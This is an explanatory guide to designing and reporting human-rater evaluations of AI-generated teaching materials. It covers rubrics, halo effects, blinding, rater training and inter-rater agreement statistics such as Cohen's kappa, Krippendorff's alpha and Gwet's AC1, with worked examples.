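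The teachers had no detailed rubric, so the researchers worked out afterwards which features went with a high rank. Length mattered most, with hints of 80 to 160 words ranking four or five places above shorter or longer ones. Reading level came next, and whether a hint contained an error mattered much less. Most of the errors were subtle. Several hints, for example, suggested code that compares a piece of text with a single character, a comparison that is always false in Java. The teachers also took only about 46 seconds over pairs totalling 500 words, which an average reader would need about two minutes to read. They may have been right to reject some hints on length alone, but choices made that quickly are not a reliable way to catch a faulty line of code.

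Researchers have also used comparative judgement on maths exam questions, explanations and written feedback to teachers, so it can be applied to teaching materials, but how well it works for AI-written ones is less certain. Much of the evidence comes from the method's advocates. Jones co-wrote both reviews cited here, and *The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) defends the method against a published critique by Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs.

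### Writing a criterion

Unless raters are making a purely overall comparison, each criterion should name only one quality, so that they know what they are judging. If the criterion is "clear and accurate", raters have no sensible way to score a quiz that is clear but wrong.

"Engaging" looks like one quality, but one teacher may take it to mean humour, another an attractive layout and a third everyday examples. It also asks adults to guess how 12-year-olds will feel. To replace it, the department has to decide what it wants from an engaging quiz. Suppose it wants students to apply science to situations they know. The criterion could then be "Students have to apply science to an everyday situation", with these levels:

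| Level | What the rater sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No question mentions an everyday situation | "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" |
| 2 | At least one question does, but students can answer without using it | "Mia keeps plants in her fish tank. Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" |
| 3 | In at least one question, students have to use the situation to answer | "The plants in Mia's fish tank give off bubbles at midday but none at night. Why?" |
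| Cannot judge | The rater doesn't know whether these students would recognise the situation | |

Two teachers who disagree about a quiz can now point to the question that determined its level. The new criterion is narrower than the old one, because a quiz can reach level 3 and still bore the class, so the department should ask students directly if it wants to know whether they enjoy the quizzes.

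Every level of a rating scale should have a description. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited how readily Google's Gemini models flatter their users. Four AI judges scored responses from 1 to 5 with a rubric that described only 1, 3 and 5. They gave a 2 or a 4 for flattery in at most 3.3% of their votes, so the scale effectively had three points. Human raters may use undescribed levels more freely, but they have to decide for themselves what those levels mean.

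It also helps to specify what each category excludes. When Brown and colleagues sorted their 100 hints by type, two researchers working separately agreed on only 65%, mostly because they had different ideas of "developing understanding". The clarified definition requires a general rule that the student could use in future programs. Advice that applies only to the current code belongs under "guiding", and generic praise such as "you're so close" fits neither category.

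Without a "cannot judge" option, a rater who has no idea will probably choose the middle of the scale, and nobody can tell that score from a considered one. Raters sometimes need this option: 6 of the 35 teachers who answered Brown and colleagues' survey said they needed to know more about the student to decide whether a hint was suitable. The report should count "cannot judge" answers but leave them out of the average. If half the panel can't judge a criterion, either the criterion or the choice of raters is wrong.

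The wording of each criterion should be final before rating starts. In StudentBench, the criterion on test-taking strategies covered weaknesses with the exam's format in 590 of the maths reviews and strategy more broadly in the other 546. The researchers pooled both sets, so the ranking mixes answers to slightly different questions.

### The halo effect

Even when criteria are well written, raters may not judge each one separately. Their general impression of the material can affect their scores across criteria, which is called the *halo effect*. For example, a teacher who enjoys a quiz's lively wording may also score it higher for accuracy.

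Keough's audit may contain an example, although it was not an education study. Five people rated 73 of the Gemini responses on how much the model flattered the user and on whether it refused the request. A response can do both, for instance by praising a dubious tax claim and then declining to support it. But the raters' two scores correlated at 0.71, so the raters seem to have treated refusing and not flattering as nearly the same thing. An AI judge's two scores for the same responses correlated at only 0.07.

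Keough says the panel was not independent, as it consisted of the author, three family members and one other person. The 73 responses were also unusual, because Keough chose ones on which the AI judge's repeated votes had differed. Across all 8,830 responses, the judge's two scores correlated at 0.36. For three other AI judges, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 on a sample of 1,200.

Two qualities may really go together, so a high correlation between their scores doesn't prove a halo effect. Keough leaves open whether people should separate them. Random error in the AI judge's scores would also lower the correlation, so a low one doesn't show that the judge was better at telling the qualities apart. Its flattery scores correlated at only 0.23 with the human panel's.

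If there is a halo effect, a long rubric gives much less information than it seems to. Suppose a panel averages k criteria, and every pair of them correlates at r. The average is then about as informative as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) unrelated criteria. For ten criteria, that is 1.4 when r is 0.71 and 6.1 when r is 0.07. A win for model A on all ten criteria may therefore reflect little more than one general preference.

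The department can reduce the halo effect by having teachers score all the quizzes for accuracy in one sitting and for clarity in another, so that they don't see the accuracy scores when they judge the wording. It also helps to ask teachers to write down the error behind any low accuracy score, because teachers who only vaguely dislike a quiz won't have an error to write down.

A study can also test for a halo effect directly by having someone outside the panel copy a few sound quizzes and put one wrong answer in each copy's key. For each quiz, some teachers rate the original and others rate the copy. The questions are worded identically, so if the copies score consistently lower for clarity, the teachers are probably letting the error affect their judgment of the wording. With only three teachers, differences in severity could produce the same gap, so each teacher should see some originals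 and some copies.

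## Recruiting, blinding and training the raters

The department's three science teachers know what their classes have covered and which words will confuse them. But a biologist may miss an error in a physics quiz, and none of the three is 12 years old. Different raters suit different criteria:

| Raters | Judge well | Often miss | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom teachers | Fit to the class, ease of use | Errors outside their own subject | They may fear that AI will replace them, or hope it will save them work |
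| Subject specialists | Accuracy, including subtle errors | What beginners find hard | They may have written the competing material |
| Students | Whether they understood and enjoyed it | Factual errors, advice whose value they can't yet see | They may favour whatever gets homework done fastest |
| Crowd workers | Plain wording, obvious faults | The curriculum, classroom practice | Pay per task rewards speed |
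| The study's authors | What each criterion is meant to cover | Problems they didn't foresee when writing the rubric | They usually hope for a particular result |

One solution is to give each group the criteria it can judge. *How Google's AI can help transform health professions education* (Schaekermann and Jhun, 2025) describes a blind comparison of two Google models as medical tutors. Medical students played learners in 50 scenarios, talked to both models and compared them on criteria such as enjoyment and ease of understanding. Physicians who teach then read the conversations and judged the teaching, with a median of three reviewing each pair of conversations. Both groups leaned towards LearnLM. The students preferred it most strongly for enjoyment, which the physicians could hardly have judged from a transcript.

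Students are less reliable on the quality of teaching. *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) compared 472 students' opinions of feedback with experts' ratings of the same feedback. The students' opinions depended largely on how credible they found the provider, and much less on the feedback's quality. Glessmer (2025) notes in a summary of the study that very few students mentioned advice on how to learn, although many of the messages contained some. In a blinded experiment with 90 students, *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich and colleagues, 2025) found that teachers' feedback improved students' work the most, yet students rated it less fair than feedback from peers or a language model.

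People who wrote the competing material are good at finding faults but poorly placed to judge which version is better. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons*, two lesson designers compared AI-written lessons for training tutors with their own. They noticed that the AI usually explained why the right answer was right but not why the others were wrong. But they knew which lessons were theirs, and their own had already been through several rounds of review. The same applies to a study's authors, who are best used to test the rubric before the real raters start.

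A study should report each rater's role, subject, years of teaching, pay, hours worked and any tie to the authors or the AI's vendor. It should also report raters' use and opinion of AI, but it's better to ask about those after the rating, because raters could guess from the questions what the study is about. Readers can use the hours to judge whether raters had enough time for the task. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompts affect language models, three undergraduates made 10,800 judgments in about six hours each, or one every six seconds. That may be enough time to check a short answer against a key, but it is too little to rate a lesson plan.

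Volunteers may also differ from other teachers. If 30% of science teachers are keen on AI, and they are three times as likely as the rest to volunteer for a study of it, they will make up 56% of the volunteers (0.9 ÷ 1.6). A department can avoid this by drawing names at random from the staff list and giving those teachers time off other duties to do the rating. It should still report how many declined.

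### Google's arena for learning

The choice of raters can change which model comes first. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) compared five models as tutors: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. In the first stage, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios. Each scenario set a topic, learning goal, type of student, opening message and rough plan for the conversation. The educator worked through it with one model, then another, and chose the conversation that better enabled them to reach the goal. This produced 1,333 match-ups.

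In the second stage, 206 educators and other experts read the conversations. They rated each tutor on 25 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly", and then chose which had tutored better and which had done more to help the student reach the goal. They made 4,306 assessments, about 3.2 per match-up.

The role-players ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o joint first for reaching the learning goal, while the experts put Gemini clearly ahead. Excluding ties, the experts also judged Gemini the better tutor in 61% of its match-ups with ChatGPT-4o and 82% of those with GPT-4o.

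The LearnLM Team thinks the two groups differed because what students find helpful at the time often isn't good teaching. One role-player wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. This explanation is plausible, but the groups also answered under different conditions. The experts had just filled in a long rubric about good teaching, which may have led them to give teaching quality more weight. The role-players had to wait for replies, and several complained that Gemini was slow, one after a ten-minute wait. An expert reading the transcript later may not have known about the delay. Since the role-players were teachers imagining themselves as students, their tie is only indirect evidence of what students would prefer.

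Google was testing its own model with a rubric it had first developed for its LearnLM models. Hiding the models' names stopped raters from favouring Gemini by name, but the criteria could still have suited Gemini. The published numbers also suggest that Gemini took part in every match-up. The team reports an average of 6.8 role-players for each pairing in each of the 49 scenarios, which gives 1,333 match-ups if the four rivals were each paired only with Gemini. All ten possible pairings would have needed more than 3,300. If Gemini was in every match-up, the order of the other four models depends entirely on how each did against it.

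The team published no agreement coefficient, although three experts per match-up would have been enough to calculate one. Without it, the 61% is hard to interpret, because the experts may have agreed about each match-up, with Gemini winning 61% of them, or split on nearly every one. All five models have since been superseded, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### Hiding the source

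*Blinding* a panel means hiding the source of each material from the raters. Someone outside the panel gives every quiz a random code and keeps the key until all the scores are in. The raters don't need to know which models are in the study or how many quizzes came from each.

Raters can recognise a model by more than its name and layout. The role-players in Google's arena used the same interface for every model, but ChatGPT-4o often used emojis, Gemini was slow and some models' equations came out garbled. A teacher who used ChatGPT every day might well have recognised it. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) found that students generally couldn't tell a teacher's feedback from a language model's, but a few features clearly revealed the source.

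The department can check its blinding by asking each teacher, after all the scoring is done, to guess where every quiz came from and explain why. If 20 quizzes are the model's and 20 the textbook's, a teacher guessing at random will get between 14 and 26 right about 95% of the time. A teacher who gets 32 right has probably noticed something that identifies the source. The department should check each teacher's guesses separately, because the panel's average can be close to chance even if one teacher could identify the sources.

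Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers one feedback message each on a badly written learning goal. Each message was written by an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT. Of the 262 trainees who guessed the source, 41% were right, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among those who received ChatGPT's feedback, trainees who attributed it to a fellow student rated it 1.2 points more useful, on a scale of 1 to 10, than those who recognised it as AI. However, the trainees guessed before they rated, which probably made them think more about the source.

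Guessing afterwards also has a drawback, because people may base the guess on how much they liked the material. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which thousands of people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-generated. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The same link appeared in an experiment where people rated poems first and guessed second. If the textbook's quizzes are better, teachers who assume that good quizzes are human-made will guess well without recognising the source. Asking teachers for their reasons helps to separate these guesses from recognition. A teacher who says "It's clearer" is judging quality, but one who says "ChatGPT always ends like this" has recognised the source, which means the blinding failed.

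If one teacher did recognise the sources, the department can repeat the analysis without that teacher's scores and report both results.

### How an AI label changes ratings

Raters often score material lower when they believe AI wrote it. Jacobsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mertens and colleagues attached random labels to AI-written feedback. Teachers rated it less credible, useful and fair when the label named AI, and 73% preferred the version labelled as a teacher's. *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025) reports that 472 students lowered their ratings of AI feedback once they knew its source. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 students at first rated AI and teacher feedback about equally, but after learning the sources they lowered their ratings of the AI feedback and raised their ratings of the teacher's.

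In another experiment the label mattered less. The 173 students in *Quality counts?* preferred the better feedback whichever label it carried, although they trusted a language model less than an educator.

An AI label can even work in the AI's favour. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed deliberately misgraded student work. When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought AI had given it. When it was too generous, PsyPost reports, the label made no difference. Because the effect varies so much with the task, researchers can't correct the results of an unblinded study by adding a fixed amount to the AI's scores.

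Sometimes the reaction to AI is worth measuring, for example if parents will know that AI wrote the quizzes. Researchers can collect blind scores first, then reveal the sources and ask the raters to score the materials again.

### Randomising the order

Raters get tired, and their standards shift as they see more quizzes. If each teacher becomes stricter by 0.01 points per quiz and scores the model's 20 quizzes before the textbook's 20, the order alone will lower the textbook's average score by 0.2 points relative to the model's.

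Giving each teacher a different random order removes this advantage on average, but with only three teachers, one source can still appear mostly near the start by chance. Shuffling within blocks of four quizzes, two from each source, is safer. In paired comparisons, the source that appears first should also be random.

### Raters who use chatbots

Blinding achieves little if a rater pastes the quiz into a chatbot and copies its score. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their work on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they had used it in only 1% of 712,930 submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers.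 Researchers paid for nearly all of them, including all 60 known to break an explicit ban. The true rate may be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, which the study didn't cover.

The heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions. A panel of five drawn at random from this group of workers would include at least one of those heavy users 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Judging from the published figures, even the heavy users seem to have had help with only about one submission in twenty. But help was more common in longer tasks, so it may be more common when raters have 40 quizzes to rate.

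Scores copied from a chatbot are also hard to spot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers written by a language model. The most common signs were an AI-like style and suspicious speed. A score of "4 out of 5" has no writing style, so speed may be the only clue. Checking agreement won't expose the copying either, because two raters who copy from the same chatbot will agree unusually well.

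Of those 44 researchers, 31 had taken precautions, so precautions can fail. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, banned AI, blocked automated browsers and flagged anyone who copied text. It also hid three attention checks among every 30 posts and dropped the ratings of people who failed two. A simpler option for a school is to have its teachers do the rating together in one room, without talking.

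Raters shouldn't see an AI's scores before giving their own, even if they are free to change those scores. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 crowd workers, workers who saw a language model's suggestions chose labels closer to those suggestions. They became more confident but no faster. Models also scored much better when the researchers marked them against these workers' labels, by as much as 0.56 in one category on a scale from 0 to 1.

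### Training

Training begins with a few example quizzes, each shown with its score on every criterion and the reason for that score. Borderline cases are the most useful, such as a quiz that just misses the top level. The teachers then score a practice set of perhaps five to ten quizzes alone, compare their scores and discuss the differences. They should add whatever they decide to the rubric, so that someone repeating the study can follow the same rules. After that, each teacher works alone on quizzes that weren't in the practice set.

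The study of tutor-training lessons followed most of these steps. GPT-4o wrote 15 lessons, using five prompting methods on each of three topics. The methods ranged from writing the whole lesson at once to writing it in five parts. Two experienced maths tutors practised together on a sample of AI lessons until they agreed well enough, then independently judged whether each lesson met each of 17 codes. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.72. They settled the remaining disagreements in discussion with a third reviewer with a similar background.

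Lessons written in three parts did best, meeting an average of 14.67 of the 17 codes, compared with 14 for lessons written in four parts and 10.67 for those written in one step. Across the three topics, the three-part method was 12 judgments ahead of the one-step method but only two ahead of the four-part method. If each tutor's pass rate was close to that in the final ratings, a kappa of 0.72 means the two tutors disagreed on roughly 25 of their 255 judgments. Settling a couple of those disagreements differently could have erased the lead over the four-part method. The lead over the one-step method is much safer, at least for these lessons.

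A single kappa for all 17 codes may also overstate how well the tutors agreed. In the final ratings, every lesson met eight of the codes, so those eight had no effect on the ranking and were probably easy to agree on. The tutors may have agreed less on the other nine, which included clarity of writing and the quality of feedback.

The tutors' kappa is informative because it describes their ratings before they settled their disagreements. Suppose two teachers agree on 28 of 40 quizzes and then discuss the other 12 until they agree on all of them. Their original 70% agreement is evidence of how clearly the rubric guides raters. Discussing every disagreement until it is settled produces 100% agreement however clear the rubric is, and one teacher may simply have deferred to a more senior or stubborn colleague. A study should therefore keep the original scores even if it uses the settled ones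 in its results.

High agreement after training can also come from reading the rubric too narrowly. For example, if a criterion requires students to apply science to an everyday situation, the teachers might start giving the top level to any question that names a person and asks "why". They would then agree almost perfectly, but they would give the top level to "Mia has a fern. Why do plants need light?", which students can answer while ignoring Mia and her fern. A question about which bicycle tyre grips best in the rain would get a lower level, even though it meets the criterion.

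To test for this, the department can give the written rubric and ten of the quizzes to a colleague who missed the training. If the trained teachers agree with each other far more than with the colleague, they are probably using rules that aren't in the rubric.

Choosing raters for their consistency can create a similar problem. For *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, a study of replies to online propaganda, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) started with five student judges and kept the two most consistent for the final test. These two preferred the improved replies more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that careful judges can see a difference, but the three excluded judges might have seen a smaller one.

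Even well-trained raters can *drift*: their standards change as they work. To check for this, the department can give five quizzes from the first day new codes and mix them into the last day's pile. Suppose the three teachers' average for those quizzes falls from 3.8 to 3.4. If a teacher's score for the same quiz typically varies by about 0.5 from one day to another, a fall of 0.4 across 15 repeated scores is probably real, though the same fall in one teacher's five scores could easily be chance. If the panel has drifted, the teachers can review the worked examples and rescore the later quizzes.

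### Who scores which materials

If every teacher scores every quiz, the department gets the most information but also has the most work to do. With 40 quizzes and three teachers, it could choose among these designs:

| Design | Each teacher scores | Total scores | Quizzes scored by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | All 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Overlapping | 10 shared quizzes and 10 others | 60 | 10 |
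| Separate | 13 or 14 different quizzes | 40 | 0 |

If two teachers score separate quizzes, it is impossible to calculate their agreement. Percentage agreement is the number of quizzes they scored the same divided by the number they both scored, and here both numbers are zero. Comparing their averages doesn't solve the problem. If teacher A's quizzes average 4.0 and teacher B's 3.0, B may be stricter or may have had worse quizzes. Allocating the quizzes at random makes a large difference in quality less likely, so the gap gives a rough idea of severity. But A and B could produce these same averages even if they held opposite opinions of every quiz.

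The overlapping design suits long materials such as lesson plans, where having every rater score everything would take too long. Jacobsen and colleagues used it to measure the quality of their 30 feedback messages. Two raters coded ten of the messages, and one rater coded the other 20. Ten shared messages give only a rough estimate of agreement. If two raters agree on eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 49% to 94%. The shared materials should be selected at random, and raters shouldn't know which ones are shared, because they may score those more carefully.

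In overlapping and separate designs, each teacher should score equal numbers of quizzes from each source, ideally scoring both sources' quizzes on the same topic. A strict teacher then lowers both sources' averages equally, so the comparison stays fair. If teacher A scored all the model's quizzes and teacher B all the textbook's, B's strictness could be mistaken for a fault in the textbook's quizzes.

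## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no and graded judgements

Suppose two of the science teachers check 100 AI-written quiz questions for accuracy and either accept or reject each one:

| | Teacher B accepts | Teacher B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A accepts | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Teacher A rejects | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The teachers both accepted 92 of the 100 questions and both rejected 2, so their *percent agreement* is 94%. Every study should report this figure, because readers can understand it without knowing any statistics. But it is high here mainly because both teachers accepted nearly every question. If teacher B had accepted all 100 without reading them, the two would have agreed on 95.

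Percent agreement also depends on the number of options. Two people who choose at random will agree half the time if there are two options, but a fifth of the time if there are five. Agreement of 60% is therefore poor for a yes-or-no check but may be respectable on a five-point scale.

### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Each teacher accepts 95% of the questions. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the questions and both would reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the expected agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is then:

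kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

The teachers' agreement was 3.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

Now suppose the teachers check 100 questions from a much worse source. They both accept 47, both reject 47 and disagree on the other 6, with each teacher accepting 3 that the other rejects. Agreement is still 94%, but each teacher now accepts half the questions, so the expected agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.44 ÷ 0.5 = 0.88.

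The teachers disagree on six questions in each set. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on about 9.5 questions in the set where each rejects five, and on 50 in the set where each rejects half. Six disagreements is therefore a modest improvement on 9.5 but a very large improvement on 50.

### Other definitions of chance

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines *Krippendorff's alpha* as 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement). The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, differ. With 190 acceptances and 10 rejections, that chance is 2 × (190 ÷ 200) × (10 ÷ 199), or 9.55%. The teachers disagreed on 6% of the questions, so alpha is 1 − (0.06 ÷ 0.0955) = 0.37.

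Alpha calculates chance agreement from a single rejection rate pooled across raters, whereas kappa uses each rater's own rate. The two therefore differ when one rater is stricter, though usually only slightly. Suppose teacher A rejects 20 of 100 questions and teacher B rejects only five, all among those 20. Kappa is 0.35 and alpha is 0.32, because alpha counts the difference in strictness as disagreement, while kappa allows for it when calculating chance agreement.

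*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa but defines chance agreement very differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that raters know the right answer for most items and in effect toss a coin for the rest. Raters can then agree by luck only on items where at least one of them is guessing, and they will agree on half of those.

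Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two categories. If p is the average acceptance rate, the estimated share is 4 × p × (1 − p). This is 100% when raters accept half the items, as coin-tossers would, and approaches zero when they accept nearly all of them. Half of that share, 2 × p × (1 − p), is the expected agreement. For the mostly sound questions it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. (With more than two categories, the expected agreement is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.)

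| Coefficient | What "chance" means | Expected agreement, faults rare | Value, faults rare | Value, half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unrelated verdicts, with each rater keeping their own acceptance rate | 90.5% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two verdicts drawn from everyone's pooled verdicts | 90.5% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coin tosses on an estimated share of the items | 9.5% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

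In the half-rejected set, all three definitions give an expected agreement of about 50%, so the coefficients match. As faults become rarer, the expected agreement rises towards 100% for kappa and alpha and falls towards zero for AC1.

### Whether the low kappa is right

Kappa's critics say that it penalises raters for working on material with few faults. Suppose each teacher correctly judges 97% of sound questions and 97% of faulty ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If 50 of the 100 questions are faulty, we would expect them to both accept 47, both reject 47 and split on six. If only two are faulty, the expected counts are 92, two and six. These are the two results above, so equally careful teachers could have produced both the kappa of 0.88 and the kappa of 0.37. Gwet makes the general point that when raters are equally accurate on both kinds of item, kappa depends on how common each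 kind is, but percent agreement doesn't.

Gwet also objects that the way kappa defines chance agreement is unrealistic. The expected agreement of 90.5% applies only if both teachers give all 100 verdicts without reading the questions. When both accept a question because they have checked it and found it sound, it seems wrong to attribute their agreement to chance.

Defenders of kappa can accept the arithmetic and still argue that the low value is appropriate. If only two questions are faulty and each teacher rejects five, at least three of each teacher's rejections are mistakes. A rejection from either teacher is then poor evidence that a question is faulty, and the low kappa reflects this.

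Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree*, so it is odd to subtract it from their agreement. They also show that in the worst possible case, where two raters each reject 10% of the items but never the same one, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. For the two teachers, who each reject five questions, AC1 would be 0.89 even if they had no rejection in common. If teacher B accepted everything unread, AC1 would rise from 0.93 to 0.95, while kappa would fall to zero.

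Gwet's own example has a similar weakness. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd because the raters obviously agree, but they never agreed on who belonged in the rare category. One rater put two people there and the other put five different people there, so the data contain no evidence that they could identify that category.

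Gwet shows mathematically that AC1 is less biased than competing coefficients. But Vach and Gerke point out that the "true" value in that proof comes from Gwet's own model, which treats each rating as either certain or random, so it isn't surprising that AC1 comes closest to it.

In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) regard kappa as a sound measure of reliability, meaning how well raters can tell the items apart. They object only to its use as a measure of agreement. A doctor who wants to know how likely a colleague is to make the same diagnosis needs a probability, which kappa doesn't provide.

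The right measure for the science department depends on how it will use the teachers' verdicts. If it wants to know how often a second teacher would confirm the first one's verdict, the answer is 94%. If it is using the teachers to find faulty questions, the case for kappa is stronger, because the teachers barely agree on which questions are faulty. Reporting only the AC1 of 0.93 would hide this disagreement.

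### Reporting the whole table

No single coefficient can show that the teachers agree about sound questions and disagree about faulty ones. De Vet and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all four counts, along with the *specific agreement* for each category. For rejections, specific agreement is twice the number of questions both teachers rejected, divided by that same number plus the number of split verdicts:

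- agreement on rejecting = (2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 2 + 3 + 3) = 40%
- agreement on accepting = (2 × 92) ÷ (2 × 92 + 3 + 3) = 97%

If one teacher rejects a question, the chance that the other also rejects it is 40%. If one accepts it, the chance that the other agrees is 97%. In the set where half the questions are rejected, both figures are 94%. A department with 40% agreement on rejections shouldn't let one teacher do all the checking.

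The 40% is based on only eight questions: the two that both teachers rejected and the six on which they disagreed. Its 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 74%.

Even the full table can't show which teacher is right when they disagree. Perhaps only two questions are faulty and the six splits are false alarms, or perhaps all eight are faulty and each teacher missed three. The difference matters a lot for students, and someone can settle it in a few minutes by checking the six disputed questions against a textbook. A study should do this and report the result.

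### Three or more raters

*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to larger panels. For each question, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. With three teachers there are three pairs, so a unanimous question scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of these scores across all questions. The expected agreement is calculated from the panel's overall rates, as in Scott's pi.

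Suppose a third teacher checks the same 100 questions and also rejects five. All three accept 90 questions and reject two, and they split two to one on the other eight. The observed agreement is (92 + 8 × 1/3) ÷ 100 = 94.7%. Of the 300 verdicts, 15 are rejections, so the expected agreement is still 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Fleiss's kappa is 0.042 ÷ 0.095 = 0.44. For the original two teachers, Fleiss's kappa is 0.37, the same as Cohen's kappa, because they each rejected the same number of questions.

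A panel's average can hide one rater who judges differently from the others, so kappa is also worth calculating for each pair of teachers.

Fleiss's kappa needs a rating from every rater on every item. Alpha needs only two ratings per item, so it is more suitable when a teacher skips questions or ticks "cannot judge". In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted ratings at random from simulated data. Alpha stayed accurate even with half the ratings missing, while Fleiss's kappa, calculated only on the items with no gaps, was off by more than 20%. Alpha doesn't correct for gaps that aren't random, such as when teachers skip the questions they find hardest. It also can't use items with a single rating, so if teachers share only ten quizzes, it measures agreement on those ten alone.

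### Graded scores

On a graded scale, a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 3, but ordinary kappa counts both as complete failures. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose the two teachers also rate the 100 questions for clarity, from 1 to 3:

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| A gives 2 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 37 |
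| A gives 3 | 1 | 6 | 40 | 47 |
| Total | 16 | 37 | 47 | 100 |

The two raters give the same score to 76 of the 100 questions, differ by one level on 22 and differ by two levels on two. Ordinary kappa is 0.61. With *linear* weights, a difference of one level gets half credit and a difference of two gets none, so the observed agreement is 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.87. If the two raters' scores were unrelated but each rater's totals stayed the same, the expected agreement with these weights would be 0.617. Weighted kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.617) ÷ (1 − 0.617) = 0.66. *Quadratic* weights penalise the square of the distance, so a difference of one level gets three-quarters credit and weighted kappa is 0.72.

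The scores are the same in all three calculations, so researchers who report weighted kappa have to state which weights they used. They should also choose the weights before they see the data.

Alpha can also take into account how far apart scores are. Krippendorff works through an example in which four observers score 12 items from 1 to 5, with a few scores missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if the steps between them are treated as equal. For the clarity scores, alpha with equal steps is 0.72, matching quadratic kappa.

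These weights assume that raters use the whole scale. In Keough's audit of Gemini, the AI judges hardly ever gave a 2 or a 4, so nearly every disagreement would have been at least two levels wide, even when the underlying opinions differed only slightly.

*AC2* is the graded version of AC1. For the clarity scores, it is 0.73 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights, compared with 0.66 and 0.72 for weighted kappa. The gap can be much wider when scores bunch together. In *Leveraging Peer, Self, and Teacher Assessments for Generative AI-Enhanced Feedback* (Becerra and Cobos, 2025), a teacher, two classmates and the presenter scored each of 46 student presentations on 15 items, using a scale from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.22 to 0.30, and AC2 ranged from 0.58 to 0.63.

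Becerra and Cobos call the kappas weak and the AC2 values "moderate to substantial", and conclude that the evaluators agreed to a meaningful degree. They also report that pairs of evaluators gave the same score only 43% to 53% of the time. This is the most useful of the three measures, because a student can see from it that a different evaluator would change about half of the scores.

When a study will average numerical scores, the ICC is usually more useful than any of these coefficients.

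### How uncertain the coefficients are

A coefficient based on a handful of rejections is very imprecise. A simple large-sample formula for kappa's standard error, its typical error from one sample to another, is:

√(observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − expected)

Here n is the number of questions. For the first 100 questions, this is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.095 = 0.25. The 95% interval is 0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or about −0.12 to 0.86, so the teachers' agreement on accuracy could be anywhere from worse than chance to close to perfect. For the half-rejected set, the same method gives an interval of 0.79 to 0.97.

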